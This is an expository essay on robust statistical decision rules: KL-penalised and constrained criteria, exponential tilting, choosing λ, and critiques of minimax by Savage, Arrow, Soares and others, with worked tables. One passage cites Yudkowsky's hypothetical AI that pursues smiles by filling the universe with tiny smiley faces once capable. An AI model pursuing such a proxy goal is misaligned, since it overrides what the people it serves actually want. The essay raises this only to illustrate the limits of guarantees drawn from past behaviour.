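A *hard set* makes the penalty zero for some distributions and infinite for the rest. Andrews and colleagues imagine a trial run by two teams, one of which we trust completely and the other not at all. The set then contains every distribution in which the first team's data follow the model, so we treat wholesale fabrication by the second team as just as plausible as careful work. We get hard sets if we require preferences at each fixed θ to satisfy certainty independence, the Gilboa–Schmeidler axiom.

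A *multiplier* criterion uses the penalty λKL(P‖P_θ), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is a positive number. A larger λ means more trust in the model. The main axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, applied to events in the data at a fixed θ. Suppose we check whether about half the patients in a trial received the treatment, as the protocol required, and choose between two estimators if the trial passes the check. The principle requires that this choice not depend on what we would do if the trial failed. Another axiom makes λ the same at every θ, and the last is a technical continuity axiom.

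A *constrained multiplier* criterion combines the two, using a hard set for what we trust and a KL penalty for everything else. In the two-team trial, we could require the average outcomes in the first team's data to match the model while allowing the second team's data to depart from it with a penalty. The axiom that joins the two parts, indirect Pareto, concerns comparisons between a rule and a constant loss r. We must strictly prefer the rule exactly when we can split its loss and r into two parts each, so that the hard-set preference strictly favours the rule's first part over r's first part and the multiplier preference strictly favours the rule's second part over r's second part.

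### The exponential form

With a KL penalty, we can solve Nature's problem at a fixed θ exactly. Let Z be the mean of exp(L/λ) under P_θ, and suppose that it is finite. Define a new distribution P* by multiplying the probability of each data set under P_θ by exp(L/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives L = λ log(dP*/dP_θ) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the penalised loss gives, for every P,

E_P[L] − λKL(P‖P_θ) = λ log Z − λKL(P‖P*).

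A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so Nature's best choice is P*, and the penalised worst case is

λ log E_{P_θ}[exp(L/λ)].

Moving from P_θ to P* is called *exponential tilting*. It makes data sets with a high loss more probable. Suppose a rule has a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 under the model and 0 otherwise, so its mean loss is 1.

| Strength λ | Tilted probability of the loss | Penalised worst case |
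|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.70 |

As λ approaches zero, the last column approaches 10, the largest loss that has positive probability under the model. It never exceeds 10, because the KL divergence is infinite for any P that gives positive probability to an event with probability zero under the model.

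The multiplier criterion also violates certainty independence in this example. At λ = 10, it ranks the risky rule equal to a sure loss of 1.59. If a fair coin decides whether each loss counts in full or is cancelled, every expected loss is halved. The risky rule's value is then 0.63, which is better than the sure loss of 0.79. A KL penalty makes the decision maker less cautious about small stakes than about large ones, whereas with a hard set, multiplying all losses by the same positive factor doesn't change any ranking.

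Adusumilli objects to other measures of distance, such as total variation. If the loss has no upper limit, Nature can move a tiny probability to an enormous loss for only a small penalty, so the worst case is infinite for every rule. The infinite squared error in Huber's problem at a fixed n is an example. But this is an awkward reason to prefer the KL divergence, because gross errors of that kind do occur in data, and a KL penalty largely excludes them.

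### A least favourable prior and a tilted loss

So far, Nature both chooses θ and distorts the data. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues separate these roles in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2022) by distinguishing *structured* models, which someone has reasons to propose, from *unstructured* ones, which serve only to represent the fear that every proposed model is wrong. They call the unstructured models a protective belt around the structured ones. A lower λ represents greater fear.

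Adusumilli applies this to Wald's problem. The structured models pair P_θ with every possible prior for θ, and the belt contains every joint distribution of θ and the data within a KL divergence K of one of them. Replacing the limit K with the corresponding penalty λ and using the exponential form, we find that the optimal rule minimises

sup over π of ∫ E_{P_θ}[exp(L(θ, δ(X))/λ)] dπ(θ).

This is Wald's minimax problem with exp(L/λ) in place of L, so the tools of the game against Nature still apply. Ambiguity about θ still leads to a least favourable prior, and distrust of the likelihood leads to a tilted loss. With full trust in the model (λ infinite), the criterion reduces to worst-case risk.

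Hansen and Sargent also treat doubt about the prior and doubt about the likelihood separately, but their approach starts from a baseline prior and applies one penalty for changing the prior and another for changing the likelihood. Wald's criterion corresponds to no penalty on the prior and an infinite one on the likelihood.

Tilting often leaves the best rule unchanged. One example is a single normal estimate with standard error 1, which describes many large-sample problems after rescaling. Under squared error, exp(L/λ) still rises symmetrically as the estimate moves away from the truth, so reporting the estimate remains minimax. Its penalised risk is −(λ/2) log(1 − 2/λ), which is 1.12 at λ = 10 and 1.39 at λ = 4, compared with 1 under full trust in the model. When λ is 2 or less, every rule has infinite worst-case penalised risk.

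The same happens when we decide whether to adopt a policy and the loss is regret. The minimax rule is still to adopt if the estimated effect is positive. The least favourable effects are the values ±Δ that maximise (e^(Δ/λ) − 1)Φ(−Δ). At λ = 1 they are about 1.03 standard errors from zero, compared with 0.75 under full trust, and the worst case rises from 0.17 to 0.24.

Adusumilli proves that asymptotically efficient estimators, such as maximum likelihood, are optimal at any λ for symmetric estimation losses and for this adoption problem. Economists often choose less efficient methods because they distrust their models, and Adusumilli concludes that distrust alone does not justify this. The result fails when overestimates carry a larger loss than underestimates, because tilting exaggerates the asymmetry and the best estimate shifts further down as λ falls.

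This is compatible with Huber's result that the sample mean, though efficient for normal data, has infinite worst-case variance, because the two problems restrict Nature differently. In Huber's problem, Nature can move a contaminated observation further out without penalty, whereas a KL penalty rises steeply with distance. The KL limit also applies to the whole sample. Divergences add across independent observations, so a fixed K allows each of n observations a divergence of only K/n. The mild contamination in the earlier table has a divergence of about 0.09 per observation, or 9 for a sample of 100 and 90 for a sample of 1,000. Adusumilli calls the misspecification global, but for errors that recur in every observation, any fixed K becomes stricter as the sample grows.

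Adusumilli's proof that efficient estimators attain the bound also assumes a bounded estimation loss. Beran (1980), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Risk in Robust Estimation*, studied a different set of distributions, a neighbourhood of the model that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Beran warned that an estimator can be asymptotically minimax for bounded losses but far from optimal for unbounded ones, and gave the sample mean in nearly normal models as an example. I would therefore not use the efficiency result as a reason to ignore outliers.

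### Using the parts of the model we trust

Efficient estimators can also lose their advantage when we trust some parts of the model more than others. Andrews and colleagues extend the local asymptotic minimax theorem, which bounds risk near a single parameter value, to the constrained multiplier criterion. In the limit, we observe two normally distributed statistics, the maximum likelihood estimate and the sample average of the quantities whose behaviour we trust.

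Under squared error, maximum likelihood is the best estimator by their bound if we trust nothing in particular, or only the mean of that sample average. If we also trust its variances and covariances, the best estimator adds to maximum likelihood a linear correction based on how far the trusted quantities are from what the maximum likelihood estimate implies. Trusting still higher moments does not reduce the risk further. For other convex losses, and finitely many trusted moments, the best rule is a Bayes rule for a flat prior, with the loss tilted as above and the likelihood tilted to be consistent with the trusted moments.

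Suppose the maximum likelihood estimate of an effect has variance 1, and an estimate that relies only on the trusted quantities has variance 2. The linear correction is then a weighted average of the two. Minimising the penalised risk gives the trusted estimate a weight of 0.06 at λ = 10, 0.24 at λ = 3, 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.86 at λ = 0.3. The weight is 0 under full trust in the model and approaches 1 as that trust disappears.

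### How large the set or penalty should be

The last example shows that λ can matter a great deal, but the axioms do not determine its value. Hansen and Sargent add that the axioms for penalised criteria in general do not even determine the form of the penalty, just as the axioms for choice under risk do not determine a person's utility function.

Choosing ε is easy in Huber's problem because a wrong guess raises the worst-case variance only slightly. The table gives the worst-case variances for k = 1.40, the best cut-off for 5% contamination, when the true limit on contamination differs from 5%.

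| True ε | Best possible | With k = 1.40 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 2.05 | 2.18 | 7% |

Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel, in *The costs of not knowing the radius*, calculate this kind of excess for location, scale and regression models. The radius is the size of the neighbourhood around the model. When it is unknown, one can choose the value that minimises the largest such excess, which Ruckdeschel (2010) calls the minimax radius. This applies the worst-case regret criterion to the choice of the neighbourhood.

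Andrews and colleagues try the same approach for λ, with less success. In the example of two estimates with variances 1 and 2, they look for a rule whose penalised risk is never much above the best for each λ. One simple candidate reports the maximum likelihood estimate when it is close to the trusted estimate, and otherwise moves it towards the trusted estimate by their difference less a fixed threshold. Its risk is up to about 50% above the best, and a much more flexible rule does hardly any better. Always using the trusted estimate gives a risk up to 100% above the best. They say that whether to accept a 50% increase in risk to avoid choosing λ is a matter of priorities.

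Any λ we choose is in units of loss, so if we change the loss from dollars to cents, we must multiply λ by 100. We can check the choice by computing the tilted distribution and asking whether it is plausible. In the example with a loss of 10, λ = 10 raises the probability of the loss from 0.10 to 0.23. If the figure of 0.10 came from 3 losses in 30 past cases, a true probability of 0.23 would produce 3 or fewer losses about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but not absurd. At λ = 5 the tilted probability is 0.45, which would produce 3 or fewer losses only about once in 25,000 times. Unless we think the future will differ from the past, λ = 5 is too cautious.

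Past data cannot settle the matter when the doubt is about a population nobody has studied, as in the Pennsylvania example. One could assume that the national effect differs from the Pennsylvania effect by at most k, as Montiel Olea and colleagues do in the treatment problems discussed earlier. Adusumilli objects that such a bound has no basis in the decision maker's preferences, depends on how we measure distance, and makes a given gap equally worrying whether the drug helps 10% or 90% of patients. The objection has some merit, but using a single λ for all θ also assumes uniformity, which is why Andrews and colleagues need a separate axiom for it. An advantage of k is that a doctor who knows how patients in Pennsylvania differ from those elsewhere may have a view on whether the effect could differ by ten percentage points. The same doctor is unlikely to have a view on a Kullback–Leibler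 divergence of 0.07.

When no value of k or λ is easy to defend, it is more useful to compute the best action for a range of values, find where it changes, and ask experts whether a departure of that size is credible. An official whose decision changes only when k exceeds thirty percentage points probably does not need to determine k more precisely.

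## Whether the worst case is the right thing to guard against

Choosing a neighbourhood or a penalty settles how far we trust a model, but we still need a reason to judge a rule by its worst case. Wald's main reason was that we may have no prior to average over. According to Giocoli, Wald argued in his 1950 book that a prior may often not exist, or that the experimenter may not know it, and he called minimax a reasonable solution in such cases. Economists also call this kind of ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that regulators face such uncertainty and that the maximin rule is then tempting, but finds serious problems with the rule.

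Lacking a prior is a reason not to average risk over θ, but it does not by itself justify judging a procedure by its maximum risk, because worst-case regret and several other criteria can also be used without a prior. A defender of maximum risk has to show that it has some further advantage.

### An assumption and a guarantee

One possible reason to guard against the worst case is that a bound on it is easy to state and check. Steinhardt (2014) argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that a typical frequentist method comes with an explicit assumption, that the truth lies in or near a certain class, and an explicit guarantee, that the error will be at most a certain amount. For the mean of n normal observations, the assumption is that the variance is 1 and the guarantee is a risk of at most 1/n.

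Steinhardt describes the Bayesian equivalent as a guarantee that no other method does better on average, assuming the data came from the prior. He objects that it is often hard to see what a complicated prior implies, and that the assumption is rarely true. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, he suspects they depend on some weaker, unstated assumption. He concedes that this matters less to subjective Bayesians, for whom a prior describes an opinion rather than a process that generated the data.

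His favourite guarantee concerns betting on horse races after hearing what N advisers would bet. We can choose the bets with the Hedge algorithm, which we used earlier to compute approximate minimax rules. If losses are between 0 and 1, its average loss over T races is at most √(2 ln N / T) above the best adviser's. With ten advisers, the gap is at most 0.1 after 461 races, and with a billion, after 4,145. The bound requires no probabilities for the races and holds even if somebody has rigged them. But it is relative to the best adviser, so if all the advisers are bad, we will do badly too.

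Steinhardt also denies that the complete class theorem favours Bayesians. He says the theorem shows that every local optimum is a Bayes rule, but that many of these rules are horrible and the theorem gives no way to choose between them. One horrible Bayes rule is to always report 1/2 for a coin of unknown bias. The minimax criterion does select a rule and a corresponding prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied in the comments on Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism is a background theory rather than a toolbox of algorithms. In his view, when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. He would give up the theory only if it returned wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior.

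The least favourable prior cannot supply this explanation for the coin, because that prior changes with the number of tosses. A better explanation is that the minimax rule suits people who expect p to be near 1/2. Yudkowsky seems right that we need this kind of reasoning to decide whether a guarantee is worth having. But the reasoning uses a prior, and Steinhardt is also right that the background theory doesn't provide one.

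### A guarantee for people who disagree

Savage offered a different defence in his 1951 review of Wald's book. As Giocoli recounts, he thought individuals never need the minimax rule, because they always have some opinion about the unknown facts. But a group that must act together may need it if its members disagree and nobody's probabilities have priority. Every member can accept a worst-case guarantee, because the average risk under any prior is at most the worst-case risk.

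This argument is weaker than it appears. In the earlier example of the machine that may be worn, one manager might put the probability of wear at 0.1 and another at 0.5. The minimax lottery has an expected loss of 1.67 for both. Following the alarm has an expected loss of 1.28 for the first and 1.60 for the second, so both prefer it. A group whose opinions we know should consider the worst case over those opinions, which is the gamma-minimax criterion. The worst case over all priors makes more sense when we cannot list the opinions, as with the future readers of a published estimate.

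Savage lost faith in the rule. In 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" and said that little good had been found in it even as a rule of thumb (quoted in Sniedovich, *Wald's Mighty Maximin*). In a later preface to his book, Savage admitted that he had not found the justification for frequentist methods that the book had promised.

### Nature has no motive

Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 to treating Nature as an opponent. In his example, one action pays 100 in the first state and 0 in the second, while the other pays 1 in both. The worst-case criterion picks the second action. But Nature does not choose the state to hurt us, and Arrow did not see why a gain of 1 in the second state should outweigh a gain of 99 in the first.

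Sniedovich finds this a little unfair to Wald, whose 1939 paper did not mention game theory. He also quotes a reply from Hansen and Sargent, who describe a malevolent Nature as just a device for finding a lower bound on how well a rule performs. The bound is valid whatever determines the state. Sniedovich then asks how knowing the bounds tells us which rule is best, and the reply does not answer this. In Arrow's example, the second action guarantees 1 and the first guarantees 0, but we still need a reason to rank the actions by those guarantees.

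### When one scenario makes the decision

An example from Sniedovich shows how much a single scenario can matter. An agency can choose among five projects that offer different levels of protection for a public facility against natural disasters. The table gives each project's total cost, including damage, in millions of dollars under five scenarios of increasing severity. The last column, which is not in the original, gives each project's worst regret.

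| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Very high protection has the lowest worst-case cost. Compared with high protection, it costs $6 million more in each of the first four scenarios and saves $1 million in the fifth. Its average cost is lower only if the fifth scenario has a probability above 6/7, or about 86%. An official who can't name a probability for that scenario may still be sure it is below 86%, so being unable to name one is a weak reason to choose the most expensive project. Minimizing worst-case regret leads to low or medium protection.

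Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra cost as an insurance premium against great harm. That is a good way to judge the cost, but the criterion doesn't compare the premium with the harm. It selects very high protection whether the fifth scenario would do $7 million or $500 million of damage under high protection. At $500 million, very high protection would be cheaper on average if the scenario had a probability above 1.2%, and most people would probably buy it.

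We could drop the fifth scenario if it is too remote to matter, but that requires a judgment about its likelihood. Steinhardt conceded in his exchange with Yudkowsky that we can do nothing without some such judgment, since for all we can prove, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. He added that Bayesians don't solve this problem either, because they just give such possibilities a low prior probability. This is fair, but assigning a low probability is easier to accept than having to choose between ignoring a scenario and letting it determine the whole decision.

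We can also leave out too many possibilities. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that has always produced smiles by making people happy, until it becomes capable enough to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces instead. A guarantee based on its past behaviour would not cover the new situation.

### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues against maxmin expected utility, including worst-case risk as a special case. His example is a friend he calls Sir Percy, who knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Percy will not pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1.10 on heads, because if the probability is 0.4 he loses 6 cents on average. He refuses the same bet on tails for the same reason. But he happily takes both bets together, which earns him 10 cents for certain.

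Soares describes two Bayesians who would make the same choices. Paranoid Perry believes that Nature settles every ambiguity against him after seeing what he chose. Cautious Caul believes that a version of himself exists for each possible bias of the coin, and cares only about the version with the worst odds. The argument then has three steps:

1. A maxmin chooser behaves like Perry or Caul.
2. Perry's belief is unreasonable because no evidence of Nature's indifference could change it. Caul's preference is unreasonable because utilities already include everything we care about, including any concern for the unlucky, so we should accept a loss of utility in one case for a larger gain in an equally likely one.
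3. The maxmin rule is therefore unreasonable too, at least for an ideal reasoner.

Soares adds an example to show that the rule does not even make people cautious. We face one of two boxes, but don't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Average for A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 | $3 | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 | $5 | $10 |

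The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so a maxmin chooser who cares only about average money opens drawer A and has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. A Bayesian who also cares only about average money would open drawer B unless they thought the probability of box 1 was above 5/6.

The example does show that the maxmin rule does not protect against bad outcomes whose chances are known, just as worst-case risk does not protect against an unlucky sample. But a Bayesian who was sure of facing box 1 would take the same gamble. Soares's remedy is to use utilities that reflect how much losing $1,000 hurts, and a maxmin chooser can do that too.

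A defender can reject the main argument at several points, the most important being the step from behaviour to belief. Perry's belief is one way to arrive at Percy's choices, but the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms lead to them without any belief about how Nature responds. Calling the choices unreasonable because a Bayesian would need a strange belief to make them assumes that every reasonable choice must have a reasonable Bayesian explanation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

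Percy also doesn't always choose as a follower of Wald would. Soares imagines that a tennis match is over and that Percy thinks his probability for one player's victory should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. Soares concludes that Percy would refuse odds of a billion to one on the player of his choice. But if Percy chose the player by tossing a fair coin, he would have a 1/2 chance of winning the bet whichever player had won the match, so a worst-case chooser who evaluates lotteries as Wald did would accept. Only someone who thought Nature could change the result after the toss would refuse.

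The claim that utilities already include all reasonable caution is also open to dispute. Soares would not pay $1,000,000 for a bet that returns $2,000,001 on heads, or for the same bet on tails, though he would take both together for a certain gain of $1. His utility for money explains this, since losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help. But utility for money cannot explain the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, because every bet there pays $100 or nothing, and whatever $100 is worth to us, we should prefer the better chance of getting it. Soares therefore has to say that those choices are mistaken or that people suspect whoever filled the urn, and many people who have thought carefully about the urn disagree.

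Soares also objects that the rule divides uncertainty into two kinds arbitrarily. The division does seem arbitrary for a tennis match, but in a randomised trial or a random sample it follows from the design, which gives the probabilities of the data at each θ but no information about θ. He also says that maxmin choosers must play defensively forever, however favourable past outcomes have been. This is true of someone who applies the worst case afresh to every updated prior, but not of a minimax rule chosen in advance, such as the coin estimate (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), which approaches the true p as the number of tosses grows.

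Soares still has a good point about evidence. He would ask Percy why he isn't rich. If Percy met thousands of different coins and half of the tosses landed heads, each bet he refused would have earned him 5 cents on average. Percy should then narrow his range of probabilities for the next coin, and a maxmin chooser who refuses to do so deserves the criticism. Soares allows the maxmin rule as a rough guide for real people, who are overconfident and get diminishing returns from most goods.

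### Weighting the best case, or every case equally

The disaster example suggests looking for something less extreme. Under Hurwicz's rule, which averages the best and worst cases with weights w and 1 − w, medium protection scores 3w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 11w. Comparing the five scores gives the following choices:

| Weight on the best case | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | Very high |
| 1/7 to 1/4 | High |
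| 1/4 to 1/3 | Medium |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Low |
| Above 1/2 | None |

The rule allows any degree of caution, but w is not a probability and no evidence bears on it. A weight of 0.2 would be hard to defend against one of 0.3, though the two lead to different projects. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. If medium protection cost $3 million instead of $8 million in the fourth scenario, its score would stay the same. Every rule that depends only on the best and worst cases has this defect, including rules whose weights vary with the gap between them. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz was more interested in this whole family of rules.

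The equal-weights rule, often named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every scenario as equally likely and minimises the average cost. Low protection has the lowest average, $6.0 million, followed by medium protection at $6.2 million. But suppose the fifth scenario could result from a flood, an earthquake or a storm, and we list these separately, making seven scenarios. Only the list has changed, but medium protection now has the lowest average, at $8.43 million against $8.57 million for low protection. Worst-case cost has the advantage that it does not depend on how we divide the scenarios.

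Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection would count against every plausible rule, because all of them are sensitive to such divisions. As in the first half of Milnor's proof, if relabelling or splitting states makes no difference, only an option's lowest and highest payoffs can matter. An option with utilities of 2, 1 and 1 in three states is then as good as one with 2, 2 and 1, although the second is better in one state and no worse in the others.

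We can avoid this conclusion only by giving up symmetry, transitivity, the independence of irrelevant alternatives or the claim that splitting a state makes no difference. The worst-case criterion and Hurwicz's rule accept it and so violate dominance. Minimax regret violates both dominance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. We could break ties in the worst case by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but then splitting a state can change the ranking.

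The violations are not equally serious. We can discard dominated options before applying the worst-case criterion, but the resulting ranking is no longer transitive. The equal-weights rule is harder to repair, because we would need a correct list of states. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably increase their number enormously.

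### A worst case within each hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of research on AI alignment, combines a prior with worst cases. A hypothesis h in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. A policy's score under h is its highest expected loss over the distributions in h, and its overall score averages these with prior weights w(h):

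Σ w(h) · max over P in h of E_P[loss].

Suppose a very long series of machines arrives and we have no test for wear. As before, running a worn machine loses 10 and repairing a sound one loses 4. One hypothesis is that each machine has at most a 10% chance of being worn, whatever happened with earlier ones. The other is that anything could happen. We give the first a weight of 0.1 and compare two policies by their worst-case average loss over the series.

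| Policy | At most 10% worn | Anything possible | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair each machine with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Run every machine, but switch to the first policy if clearly more than 10% prove worn | about 1 | about 2.86 | about 2.67 |

If we considered only the overall worst case, we would have no reason to try the second policy. A prior that puts any positive weight on the first hypothesis gives us a reason if the series is long enough.

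Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, uses an example to answer the charge that it assumes the worst. You could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but a hypothesis can put an upper limit on that probability, and an agent that learned this hypothesis would plan accordingly. The agent considers the worst case only among the possibilities that a hypothesis leaves open.

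The first hypothesis about the machines can be true even if nobody could model what wears them out. Kosoy sees this as the advantage over an ordinary prior, which must include a full description of the world to be correct. The theory makes only the weaker assumption that the world has some simple properties we can exploit.

Averaging worst cases in this way is equivalent to taking a single worst case over a suitable set of mixtures. For one machine, the weights above allow any probability of wear from 0 to 0.91. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a way to build a set of priors for the maxmin rule, and someone must still choose the hypotheses and their weights.

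### Where a worst-case guarantee is well motivated

The case for guarding against the worst case is clearest when there is a real opponent. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting the other player's next move will lose every round to an opponent who can reproduce that prediction. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees breaking even on average against anyone. A tax office faces a similar problem because evaders adapt to its rule for choosing whom to audit. Soares agrees that we should be as careful as Perry when there is evidence of an adversary.

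A guarantee is also valuable when the person choosing the rule does not know who will use it. Someone writing a statistical package cannot ask for every user's prior, but can give a limit on the error that holds under conditions users can check. Even without these reasons, guarding against the worst case is sensible when it loses as little efficiency as Huber's estimator does on normal data.

Guarding against the worst case is poorly motivated when we have good information about θ that the criterion ignores. Under Mendel's laws, Neyman's plant had a 2/3 chance of being a hybrid. If we had to guess whether it was a hybrid and cared only about being right, the minimax rule would be to toss a coin, and we would be wrong half the time. If we guessed that it was a hybrid, we would be wrong only a third of the time.

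The minimax criterion is also a poor guide when the worst case is so bad that no action improves it, because the criterion then gives no guidance, or when the worst case comes from a scenario that we would not otherwise take seriously. A limit on expected loss may not help someone who cannot afford a single large loss, such as a small firm that one bad year would bankrupt. The firm should include the cost of bankruptcy in its losses, or limit the probability of bankruptcy directly.
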